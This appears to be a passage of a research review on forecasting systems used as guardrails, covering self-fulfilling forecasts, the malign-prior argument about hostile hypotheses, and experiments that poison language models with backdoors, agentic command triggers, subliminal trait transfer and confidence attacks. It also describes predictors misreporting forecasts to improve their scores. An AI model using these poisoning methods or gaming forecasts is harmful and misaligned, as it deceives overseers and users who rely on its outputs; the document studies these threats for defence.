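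If the chance of withdrawal is 30% when the regulator publishes nothing, a counterfactual oracle announces 30%. Shops and insurers read this, and the chance rises to 38%. Heitzig objects to the whole approach because anyone who has read the answer knows that the premise "nobody will read this" is false, so the answer describes a world the reader isn't in. In his startup example, the chance of success is 40% without a forecast, but it falls to about 31% if an oracle announces 40%.

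That objection carries less weight when the purpose of a forecast is to prevent something. Suppose a factory has a 60% chance of a leak if nobody gives a warning, and a chance of 0.6 − 0.5*p* after a warning that puts it at *p*. Announcing the fixed point, 40%, leaves a 40% chance of a leak. A counterfactual oracle announces 60%, which alarms people more and cuts the chance to 30%. Its answer is inaccurate after the announcement, but the factory is safer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* likewise argues that warnings about future risks ought to prevent what they predict.

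Erasures also create a new target for data poisoning. If the subsystem erases one answer in 100, a million questions yield only 10,000 outcomes that no forecast influenced. An attacker who falsifies 100 of them controls 1% of the evidence the oracle learns from, compared with 0.01% if it learned from every outcome.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson considers a decision maker who asks what would happen under each available option and then picks the best. Because the decision maker's choice links the forecast to the outcome, forecasting each option separately should remove the performative effect. But a single predictor can then gain by misreporting what would happen under an option so that the decision maker doesn't choose it.

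For example, suppose a regulator must choose between two clean-up methods, one that works with probability 50% and another that works with probability 25%. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest predictor leads the regulator to choose the first method and has an expected score of −0.69. If the predictor falsely gives the first method a 20% chance of working, the regulator chooses the second. That method is less likely to work, but its result is easier to predict, so the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56.

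Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and subtracting from each one's score the average score of the others. No predictor then benefits from making the result more predictable, because doing so raises all the scores equally. The decision maker also believes the most favourable forecast for each option. If one predictor reports 20% for the first method and a rival honestly reports 50%, the regulator chooses the first method, and the dishonest predictor finishes about 0.22 points behind. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker picks the best option and gets an honest forecast for it. In toy experiments, this scoring prevented manipulation. It also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more fully than taking away the reward for it did.

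Competition also removes the incentive to exaggerate in the withdrawal example if the regulator publishes the average of two forecasts and scores each predictor by its squared loss minus the other's. Each predictor then does best by reporting 50%, whatever the other reports. If one announces 100% and the other 50%, the published figure is 75% and the chance of withdrawal is 65%. The first then has an expected loss of 0.35 and the second 0.25.

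The theorem assumes that all the predictors have access to the true probabilities and don't collude. Two networks trained on the same poisoned journals would violate the first assumption. Both would give the planted answer, so neither would lose points to the other.

### Choosing among fixed points

LawZero's design separates forecasting from choosing what to announce. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training the predictor on questions of the form "what would be the probability of the event if you were to output *q*?", with *q* varied. The predictor learns how the probability depends on *q*, which here is 0.2 + 0.6*q*. The scaffold then looks for a *q* that matches the predicted probability of the event if *q* is announced.

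If there are several such values, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold's audited rules favour the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest breaking ties without regard to consequences, by picking the answer that is least committal about the future.

The division of labour is sensible because outsiders can inspect a written rule much more easily than the weights of a network. The weak point is the predictor's estimate of the reaction. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem, and Heitzig notes that only the released forecast can be checked against an outcome. If the regulator has always announced 50% and makers have withdrawn half of the compounds, the records are equally consistent with the true reaction, with no reaction at all, and with a reaction so strong that every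 forecast comes true.

Bengio and colleagues propose creating small artificial situations in which forecasts have known effects and adding the results to the training data. This would teach the predictor that forecasts can affect outcomes, but not how insurers respond to a rating of 90%. The regulator could find out by varying its announcements at random, but it would then have to publish figures it believes are wrong. With so little genuine evidence, a few planted reports about how the market reacted to past forecasts could create a false fixed point. If the scaffold chooses the fixed point with the lowest predicted harm, planted evidence about harm can also influence which one it chooses.

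Heitzig argues that any choice among fixed points leaves a way to influence the outcome that a capable system could learn to use. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined entirely by a rule. The rule must do more than require that announcing the set leads to a probability inside it. In the startup case, {10%} and {90%} both meet that requirement, so someone would still have to choose between them, and the useless answer "between 0% and 100%" always meets it.

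His stronger condition considers readers who narrow the set down to a part of it and act on that part. A set *C* is self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result:

*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ is a part of *C*}.

Here *f*(*C*′) is the probability of the event when people act on *C*′. The empty set counts as a part and stands for giving no answer, so every self-consistent set includes the event's probability when the oracle gives no answer. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered sets, guarantees a smallest self-consistent set, which the oracle reports.

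The construction becomes much simpler if the oracle reports an interval and the reaction meets three conditions: the probability changes continuously with the forecast, a higher forecast never lowers it, and announcing a range never leads to a probability outside the range that its individual forecasts would produce. The reported interval then runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that someone would reach by announcing that probability, correcting it for the reaction, and repeating. In the withdrawal example, the corrections go from 30% to 38% to 42.8% and on towards 50%, so the oracle reports "30% to 50%".

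Heitzig's startup example breaks the last of those conditions, and the smallest set has gaps. It covers about 10% to 26%, plus a few isolated values above that. It leaves out the other two fixed points because the starting value of 40% is below the tipping point at 80%. A variant that treats all fixed points alike gives "10% to 90%", which is fair but not very useful to the founder.

Reporting a set would suit a guardrail, which could act on the highest probability of harm and refer wide ranges to a person. It takes away the predictor's discretion, but an adversary can still change the starting value. Raising the startup's no-forecast chance from below 80% to above 80% would switch the answer from the pessimistic fixed point to the optimistic one.

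The next table compares these methods before and after a rival plants records that make withdrawal look 10 percentage points more likely, whether or not there is a forecast. The actual reaction is 0.2 + 0.6*p* in both cases. The last row assumes that readers settle on one value in the interval.

| How the system chooses its answer | Answer from genuine records | Actual chance of withdrawal | Answer from planted records | Actual chance of withdrawal |
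|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss after announcement | 0% or 100% | 20% or 80% | 100% | 80% |
| As if nobody will read it | 30% | 38% | 40% | 44% |
| Fixed point | 50% | 50% | 75% | 65% |
| Heitzig's interval | 30% to 50% | 38% to 50% | 40% to 75% | 44% to 65% |

The fixed point is the most accurate answer when the records are genuine, but it is much more sensitive to planted records than the counterfactual answer. Planted records move the fixed point by 25 points and the event by 15, compared with 10 and 6 for the counterfactual answer. A regulator that expects tampering might reasonably publish the counterfactual figure, clearly labelled as such, and accept that it will be a little wrong.

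### The loop between training runs

Records of what a deployed answer caused may enter the dataset for the next training run. A series of runs therefore resembles the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues study, even if every run is consequence-invariant. With reactions like those in the withdrawal example, successive forecasts move toward the honest one, and the influence of a single poisoned run fades. If forgeries push the first forecast to 75% and all later outcomes are genuine, the next three forecasts are 65%, 59% and 55.4%.

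That calculation assumes that each run uses only the latest outcomes, whereas LawZero's datasets would grow and keep their old records. A predictor that averaged equal batches from every round would recover far more slowly. If the initial records showed 90%, its forecasts would fall to 82%, 77.7% and then 75%. It would need more than 13,000 rounds to come within one percentage point of the fixed point, compared with eight for a predictor that used only the latest outcomes.

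Labelling each outcome with the forecast announced at the time largely solves this. If announcing 90% led to withdrawals of 74% and announcing 74% led to withdrawals of 64.4%, those two results determine the line 0.2 + 0.6*p*, and the predictor can go straight to announcing 50%. But both the labels and the recorded outcomes must be correct. An attacker who changed the second outcome from 64.4% to 70% would make the reaction to forecasts look much weaker than it is, and the predictor would announce about 69%.

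When there are several fixed points, the effect of one poisoned run can be permanent. Imagine many startups like the one in Heitzig's example, with each year's forecast trained on the previous year's results. If the first forecast is 79%, later forecasts fall towards 10%. If forged records raise the first forecast to 81%, later forecasts rise towards 90%. Every later record is genuine, and each new forecast fits the latest results more closely. Even if developers found and deleted the forged records years afterwards, the forecasts would stay near 90% because the startups really would be succeeding at that rate. To reverse the change, someone would have to announce a forecast below 80%, against the evidence of recent years.

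People's choices between training runs can also reintroduce selection. A company might choose which predictor to develop further by comparing their accuracy in use, and customers might choose a provider by its published track record. In the withdrawal example, a provider that always announced 100% would have an average squared loss of 0.20, while an honest one would have 0.25. No training run would contain any signal about consequences, but customers would favor the provider whose forecasts had pushed the probabilities of events toward 0% or 100%. Customers can avoid this by comparing providers on the same events, because any change a forecast causes then affects both scores.

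## The argument that hostile hypotheses can capture a predictor

In every attack described so far, somebody in the real world tampers with records, chooses them or reacts to a forecast. Some AI safety researchers argue that a predictor could go wrong even if nobody has touched its data. A predictor has to consider many explanations of its data, and some of them may contain an agent who is trying to influence the predictor's answers. Such an explanation is called a hostile hypothesis. The argument began with Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor.

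### Predicting with every possible program

Solomonoff induction, which dates from 1964, treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor drops the programs that contradict the data and averages the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights.

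Suppose the data so far are 01010101. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 14-bit program prints 01 four times and then only 1s. The first has 16 times the weight of the second. If these were the only two candidates, the predictor would give a 16 in 17 chance that the next symbol is 0.

Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that two theorems make this method attractive. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions almost certainly converge to the true probabilities. On any data, the predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of a given program by at most the program's length in bits, *L*. This bound holds because the weighted average includes that program, so it gives the data at least 2<sup>−*L*</sup> times the probability the program gives them.

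No computer can carry out the full calculation. Sterkenburg also shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. At each step, such a sequence continues with a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%, much as in Dawid's example of rain that goes against the forecast.

Scientist AI's prior also gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs. If hostile hypotheses can dominate such a prior, the problem is in the posterior *P<sub>n</sub>* itself, and training the predictor to match *P<sub>n</sub>* more closely would not help.

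### How a short program could contain an adversary

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the argument in a 2016 blog post, according to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024). Nostalgebraist doubts the argument. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets it out in more detail, using the example of predicting what a person will type next.

One program could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and then find the person's keyboard. The second program might be shorter, because the universe's starting conditions may be simpler to describe than a person, and Solomonoff induction ignores running time. But the instructions for finding the keyboard would be long. A third program could simulate a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and report what the person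 types in their simulation.

A universe can have a very short description. Programmers have written Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, in as few as 6 bytes. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes would be enough to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading out predictions, though it could take anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Xu thinks it would take at least a megabyte to single out one important decision made with one version of this prior.

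Inhabitants who understood their own physics could infer that a program simulating their universe is among somebody else's hypotheses. They could also guess where that program reads its output, perhaps from one cell at regular intervals. By controlling that cell, they would control the program's predictions. They could reproduce the real data exactly until a decision they cared about, and then change the prediction.

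Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The program contains only the physics and the starting pattern, and the inhabitants themselves come up with the plan to cheat.

They can also concentrate their effort. Xu supposes that they target only predictors whose version of the prior gives the hostile universe an especially short description, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and only the one decision in 1,000 that is important. Together these choices give them an advantage of a factor of 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup>, or about 30 to 40 bits. These figures are guesses, but with an advantage of this size, the argument can work even if the hostile universe isn't much simpler than ours.

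### What the weights imply

In the harmful compound example, suppose a guardrail blocks release when the predicted probability of harm is above 5%, and only two programs fit the data. The true program gives a 30% chance of harm. The hostile program has matched it on every past record, but now gives a 0.1% chance because its inhabitants want the compound released.

| Length of the hostile program | Its share of the weight | Predictor's estimate of harm | Guardrail |
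|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer than the true program | 0.1% | 29.97% | blocks |
| The same | 50% | 15.1% | blocks |
| 2 bits shorter | 80% | 6.1% | blocks |
| 3 bits shorter | 88.9% | 3.4% | releases |
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% | 0.13% | releases |

A hostile program that is 10 bits longer than the true program has 1/1024 of its weight and does almost no harm by itself. But weights add up, so 1,024 such programs that push the prediction in the same direction would together have as much weight as the true one. If they pushed in different directions, their effects might cancel. Xu thinks one simple universe could still outweigh all the others on a particular decision.

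If both programs make definite predictions, a hostile program that is 10 bits shorter dominates until its first wrong prediction, which eliminates it. A program that gives probabilities can survive a mistake. In the last row of the table, if the regulator releases the compound and it causes harm, the hostile program's advantage falls from 1,024 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. For an identical second compound, the predictor would then estimate a 6.9% chance of harm, barely enough for the guardrail to block it.

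### The bound on total errors

A hostile program can cause all the extra loss that the theorem on total loss allows it in a single answer, so the theorem does not rule out serious trouble. Suppose the hostile program leads the true program by 10 bits, and both make definite predictions. When the hostile program first gives a wrong answer, the predictor loses about 10 bits more than the true program would have. Nobody would notice this in a long record of forecasts, because a forecaster who gives even odds on ten tosses of a fair coin also loses 10 bits.

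The theorem limits the predictor's loss in bits, but the damage an error causes has no fixed relation to that loss. One wrong answer about the compound could expose millions of people to it. Xu mentions a worse case, in which people ask the predictor what program to write and run next. The hostile agents could then supply a program that serves their own goals, and correcting the predictor afterward would be too late.

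### Whether more data would remove the problem

Some critics reply that the convergence theorem solves the problem. Given enough data, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so agents who keep distorting its predictions must eventually lose their influence. On this view, developers only need to train the predictor on enough data before they rely on it.

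This is true in the limit, but nobody knows how much data is enough. Data on which the two programs agree don't change their relative weights, so a million more accurate records could fail to reduce the relative weight of a hostile program that deviates only later. The theorem also requires a computable world, and a world that responds to an incomputable predictor's answers isn't computable.

Feedback matters more than the amount of data. If hostile agents give wrong answers only where nobody later records the truth, those answers never count against them. A regulator would give them many chances to do this, because it rarely learns whether the compounds it blocked were harmful.

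Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, partly defends the critics. The hostile agents would intervene at pivotal moments, which must be short to describe or the hypothesis would lose too much weight. The number of short descriptions is limited, so such moments must become rare. If they keep passing without interference, the predictor should eventually stop predicting it. But Wyeth adds that this could take many years. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, suggests that the simulators could also keep starting new simulations that include everything observed so far, so that the simulations' combined weight doesn't fall.

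### Whether such beliefs are simply correct

Wyeth used to think that the argument didn't describe an attack, because if the best available reasoning implies that the predictor is probably in a simulation whose owners may interfere, its users should believe this too.

Wyeth changed his mind partly because of a flaw in Solomonoff induction, which doesn't assume that the predictor is a machine in the world it predicts. Its prior doesn't favor data from a computer's sensor over data from the inside of a star, so an honest program needs bits to specify that the data come from such a sensor. A universe whose inhabitants simulate only decision makers already implies most of this information. The hostile hypothesis therefore gains weight by explaining something that should have been built into the prior.

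Wyeth compares this to an argument for God from one's own existence. In that argument, you were unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so a thinking creator probably arranged it. A reasoner who already expects to be a thinking being doesn't need that explanation.

Wyeth still lists many conditions that the hostile universe must meet. It must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly and have a lot of spare computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rivals whose behaviour they can't compute. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". That seems reasonable, since the argument would be much weaker if any one condition failed.

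Matolcsi (2024) makes the argument without Solomonoff induction in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*. In his example, humanity asks an honest oracle whether its president will later approve of going to war with aliens or of giving in to their demands. The oracle infers that simulations of such a moment take few resources to run and probably far outnumber the real one. It also infers that the likely simulators would favour the aliens and would show it a satisfied president if people gave in. It therefore predicts that giving in will satisfy the president. The oracle has no goal of its own, and this prediction is its best estimate of what it will observe.

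Matolcsi attributes the problem to two causes. First, the oracle may assign a far higher probability to being in a simulation than its users should assign to being in one themselves, because simulating an oracle alone takes less compute than simulating a whole society. Second, the users asked for a probability when they should have weighted each case by how much depends on it.

The compound example shows how much the second point matters. Suppose the predictor assigns a 99% probability to being in a simulation whose owners would show no harm after release, and a 1% probability to being in the real world, where the chance of harm is 30%. It reports a 0.3% chance of harm, and the guardrail releases the compound. If the real case counts a million times as much as a simulated one, the weighted figure is almost exactly 30%. A regulator could get the same result by asking for the probability of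 harm given that the world is real. Both remedies work only if the designers anticipated the problem.

Matolcsi, like Wyeth, doubts that any of this matters in practice, at least in the intermediate term. He expects more ordinary problems with truthful oracles to come first.

### Predictors that computers can run

A real predictor does not automatically have the guarantees or the weaknesses of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, given a suitable choice of programming language and limits on computation. We therefore learn very little about which hypotheses a neural network favours by calling it an approximation. Researchers would have to study the network's own biases to find out.

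One simple approximation uses only programs below a fixed length and running time. In the discussion under Wyeth's post, a commenter who favours this method notes that total loss is still bounded relative to any program within the limits. Another replies that the time limit would exclude accurate simulations of our universe as well as hostile ones. The remaining programs would be shortcuts, and one with goals could still choose when to make its error.

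Penalizing running time should make simulated universes less competitive. The speed prior, the version Xu describes, penalizes a program by about one bit each time its running time doubles. A universe that needs 2<sup>200</sup> steps to produce simulators would lose about 200 bits, far more than the 30 to 40 bits its inhabitants might gain by concentrating their effort. Xu notes that the penalty may not work, because a fast program can search for and run a second program that need not be efficient.

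Vanessa Kosoy argues in her review of Xu's post that a capable predictor could reason about what simulators would want without running a simulation, so speed isn't the main issue. She thinks the problem can affect any system with three features: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the system's own observations, and enough ability to work out which agents might be simulating it. The evidence for this is so far entirely theoretical, but the argument gives designers a reason to avoid the second feature, which they control.

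### Mistaking the input for the work of an AI

A related problem does not depend on other universes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) considers a model that predicts what text would follow some observation. If the observation is improbable, the model might infer that it is a prompt somebody wrote to get an answer, the model's own earlier output, or a scene from a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the model will attribute the text to another AI and predict what that AI would write.

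For example, an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 was almost certainly played by humans, but one from 2022 was almost certainly played by machines. Similarly, a request for a brilliant research paper may lead the model to predict an AI author, and if it predicts that this AI would be deceptive, the paper may be deceptive too. After writing an article about the future of AI, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 completed the author line with "an AI writer". Fine-tuning may have encouraged this answer, so it is weak evidence.

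More specific requests can increase the chance that the model attributes the text to a hostile superintelligence. Suppose the model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that one already exists and would certainly produce whatever text the user asks for. If people would have produced the text with probability 1 in 100, the chance that it comes from the superintelligence is about 1%. If that probability were 1 in a million, the chance would be 99%. Adding details to rule out an AI author makes the requested text even less probable, and a superintelligence could fake those details.

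Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling training text with its date and source, using only older data, or requesting only work that people could plausibly have done. They doubt that removing AI-written text would be enough, because a superintelligence could persuade people to write for it. They also discuss what they call anthropic capture, a version closer to Christiano's in which the model treats all its training data as the output of a simulation.

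Scientist AI should be less exposed than a text predictor to the problem of AI authors, because the regulator asks it whether the compound is harmful instead of asking it to continue a toxicology report. If it assigns some probability to an AI having written the reports in its data, it can treat them as weaker evidence without imitating the author. But this protection covers only claims recorded with a source, and anthropic capture could also affect the factual observations.

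### LawZero's reply

Bengio and colleagues describe their prior as neutral because it favours short descriptions and ignores the effects of the predictor's answers. They expect mechanisms that could sustain a difficult harmful plan to occupy only a small part of the space of causal models, since most mechanisms don't encode the necessary coordination. But in the malign prior argument, the coordination comes from agents who evolve inside the program, so the program doesn't have to encode it. The length of the shortest hostile programs also matters more than the number of hostile programs.

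They expect that the guardrail would become stricter if an explanation containing a malicious agent came to dominate. People could also discover the agent by asking the system to explain its data.

This works well against an agent inside the world the hypothesis describes. If the best explanation of the toxicology reports is that the maker forged them, the predicted harm rises and the guardrail blocks the compound. It works badly against simulators, who determine what the hypothesis predicts. If they wanted the compound released, they would make their program predict no harm, so the more weight the program had, the more permissive the guardrail would be. The program could also answer "no" when an auditor asked whether anyone was manipulating the records.

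Bengio and colleagues' sparsity argument doesn't help here, because it covers only departures from *P<sub>n</sub>*, and a hostile hypothesis that dominates *P<sub>n</sub>* is not a departure from it.

Contextualizing the data may offer better protection. Each record states who said what, when and where, and the causal models have to explain these statements rather than predict a raw stream of bits arriving at an unspecified place. An honest hypothesis may therefore avoid the extra complexity of specifying where the predictor's input is, which gave the hostile hypothesis much of its advantage in Wyeth's account. How much this helps is uncertain, because every hypothesis still has to connect words such as "compound" to events in the world.

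A guardrail that uses the highest estimate of harm among the plausible theories would also help, but it would need a cut-off below about one in a thousand against a hostile program with a 10-bit lead, and below about one in a billion against one with a 30-bit lead. Cut-offs that low would block many harmless products.

### An adversary in the hypotheses and an adversary in the data

The compound's maker has to get records into the dataset, and investigators can look for those records, remove them and retrain the predictor. The agents in a hostile hypothesis, by contrast, may not exist. They affect the answer only because the predictor gives weight to a program that contains them. This can happen even when the data is complete and genuine, in which case an audit of the sources would find nothing wrong.

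The two threats also need different defences. A test by a public laboratory can expose the maker's forgeries, but a hostile hypothesis can predict the test result correctly, keep its weight and give a false prediction on a later question. Changing the prior, or the way hypotheses refer to the data, would address the hostile hypothesis but do little about the forgeries.

Someone who plants data could still strengthen a hostile hypothesis. Each record that is twice as probable under the hostile program as under the true one shifts the balance one bit toward the hostile program, so twenty such records would turn a 10-bit deficit into a 10-bit lead. The attacker would need to know roughly what the hostile program predicts and find records that the two programs predict differently. Few such records are obvious when the programs have made the same predictions so far.

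Forged measurements would be more effective than essays about simulators, because people would write such essays whether or not their world was simulated. Suppose an attacker gets an impossible-looking laboratory result labelled as a factual observation. If the true program gives that result a one-in-a-million chance, it loses about 20 bits. A hostile program that had been 10 bits behind could then be nearly 10 bits ahead, because its inhabitants might well produce such an anomaly. Normally, forgery would be a much simpler explanation than a simulated universe, but LawZero's framework treats every factual observation as true, so the false label rules forgery out.

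## Experiments that poison language models

The case for hostile hypotheses is theoretical, but researchers can test the effects of planted text directly by poisoning a training set, training a model on it and comparing that model with a clean one. These experiments use ordinary language models, which produce text, so the results may not carry over directly to a system like Scientist AI.

### A near-constant number of documents

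The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest of these experiments. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. In the main runs, they used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text, and each document linked a trigger phrase to gibberish.

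They measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. If adding the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50, the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

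Earlier work had measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) usually poisoned 0.1% of the text. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the results could not show whether an attack's success depended on the share of poisoned text or the number of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from that of their share of the data. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

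The pattern also held in fine-tuning. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A different backdoor made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests. The researchers fitted a formula to its success rate, which gives 80% success at about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000.

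The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, not to poisoning in general. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) moved the number of examples needed from 20 to 90.

### Harder behaviours and later training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on good answers and on people's preferences between answers. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The attacks that made models produce gibberish, reveal their prompts or make false claims still had measurable effects after this further training. The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not persist. The gibberish attack persisted even when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens.

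Souly and colleagues found that their German backdoor persisted less. Further training on German questions with English answers cut its success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 and almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But this training targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who didn't know about the attack would have no reason to choose it.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) reported a more harmful backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison (about 500,000 short documents). They then used three stages of clean training to turn the models into agents that type computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue the attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared.

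When the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%.

In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of requests. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents in Souly and colleagues' study. An amount of poison that reliably produces gibberish may therefore have little effect when the intended behaviour is more complicated and the model goes through further training.

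The wording of the poison also made a large difference. Some documents showed an agent carrying out the attack, and others stated the link between trigger and command as fact, in ordinary prose. For the file-path trigger and the largest model, the prose documents achieved 92.7% and the demonstrations 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training teaches an agent new ways of responding but leaves the false belief in place. If so, this is bad news for the regulator, because a forged toxicology report also states a falsehood in ordinary prose.

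### False beliefs without a trigger

The maker of the compound wants the predictor to be wrong whenever anyone asks about its product, so it doesn't need a trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of attack with 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two rivers is longer. Poisoned models still favoured the planted answers after both rounds of further training.

Graf and colleagues ran a similar test on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using poisoned text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. The largest model preferred the chosen company 52.5% of the time when trained on clean data, 63.7% when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, and 71.5% when 0.1% were poisoned.

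The number of poisoned tokens seems to affect beliefs as well, although clean text may dilute the effect. The models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which gives the following estimates.

| Parameters | Share of tokens poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Shift toward the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
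| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |

The first two models trained on similar amounts of poisoned text and shifted by similar amounts, although the poisoned share of their training data differed by a factor of ten. In the last two rows, the model that trained on much more clean text shifted less.

Fine-tuning the models as chatbots removed most of the effect. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%. A pure predictor might never be fine-tuned this way, so the figures from before fine-tuning are probably the better guide to how planted claims would affect it.

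In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues placed false medical information in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount could produce a model that endangered patients, according to a summary by PSNet (2025), a US government patient safety website.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes gave cats as its favourite animal, although cats never appeared in the data. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.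 Later work, including *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), studies it in open models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 filtered samples.

The trait can also be harmful. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), some teachers are told to give malicious responses but again produce only number sequences. The paper attributes the transfer to a slight bias in the teacher's choices that builds up in the student during training.

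Data that looks harmless can also plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model how to respond to specific prompts that never appear in the training text, so a developer could not find the trigger by searching that text.

Subliminal learning is much weaker when the teacher and student don't come from the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared pairs of small models. When both came from the same model, 97% of students picked up the teacher's preference more strongly than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19% beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. But the largest gain in that group was 61.1 points, so an attacker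 who could try many combinations might find one that works.

Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all of a model's weights.

They also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared with the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in one family of models and 5–36% in another. In the first family, much of the signal was therefore in these frequencies, which nobody could detect by examining one record at a time.

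An attacker may not need to generate any data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a biased teacher scores existing records and the student is trained on a selection of them. This selection resembles the maker's choice of 12 clean studies out of 20.

### Attacks on confidence

A guardrail acts on a probability, so an attacker may be able to defeat it without changing which answer the model ranks first. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor that changes only a model's confidence. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. When a question contained the trigger, training pushed the options toward equal probabilities while keeping the original answer slightly more probable than the rest.

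The simplest trigger raised uncertainty on every test question in three of the models and on 97.2% of questions in the fourth. Accuracy stayed about the same. On medical questions, which the fine-tuning had not included, the attack worked 57.2% of the time in one model and much more often in the other three. Zeng and colleagues counted any rise in uncertainty as a success, so these rates don't measure how large the increases were.

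In the compound case, this attack would block a safe product. If the trigger raised the predicted probability of harm from 2% to 45%, "harmless" would still be the more likely answer, but the guardrail's 5% limit would stop the release. The maker of a harmful compound would instead want to lower the predicted probability of harm. If "harmless" was already the more likely answer, a test that checks only the top answer would miss this change. Zeng and colleagues say their method can target any distribution the attacker chooses, but they tested only the shift toward equal probabilities.

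Their attacker also has more power than someone who plants documents, because the attacker changes the loss that the model minimises in training. This attacker is more like an insider, or someone who publishes a tampered model for others to use.

A model's stated confidence may be easy to change on its own because the model represents it separately from its information about whether it is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether they are right, but represents the confidence they express in words along an almost unrelated direction. Pushing the activity along that direction changed the stated confidence.

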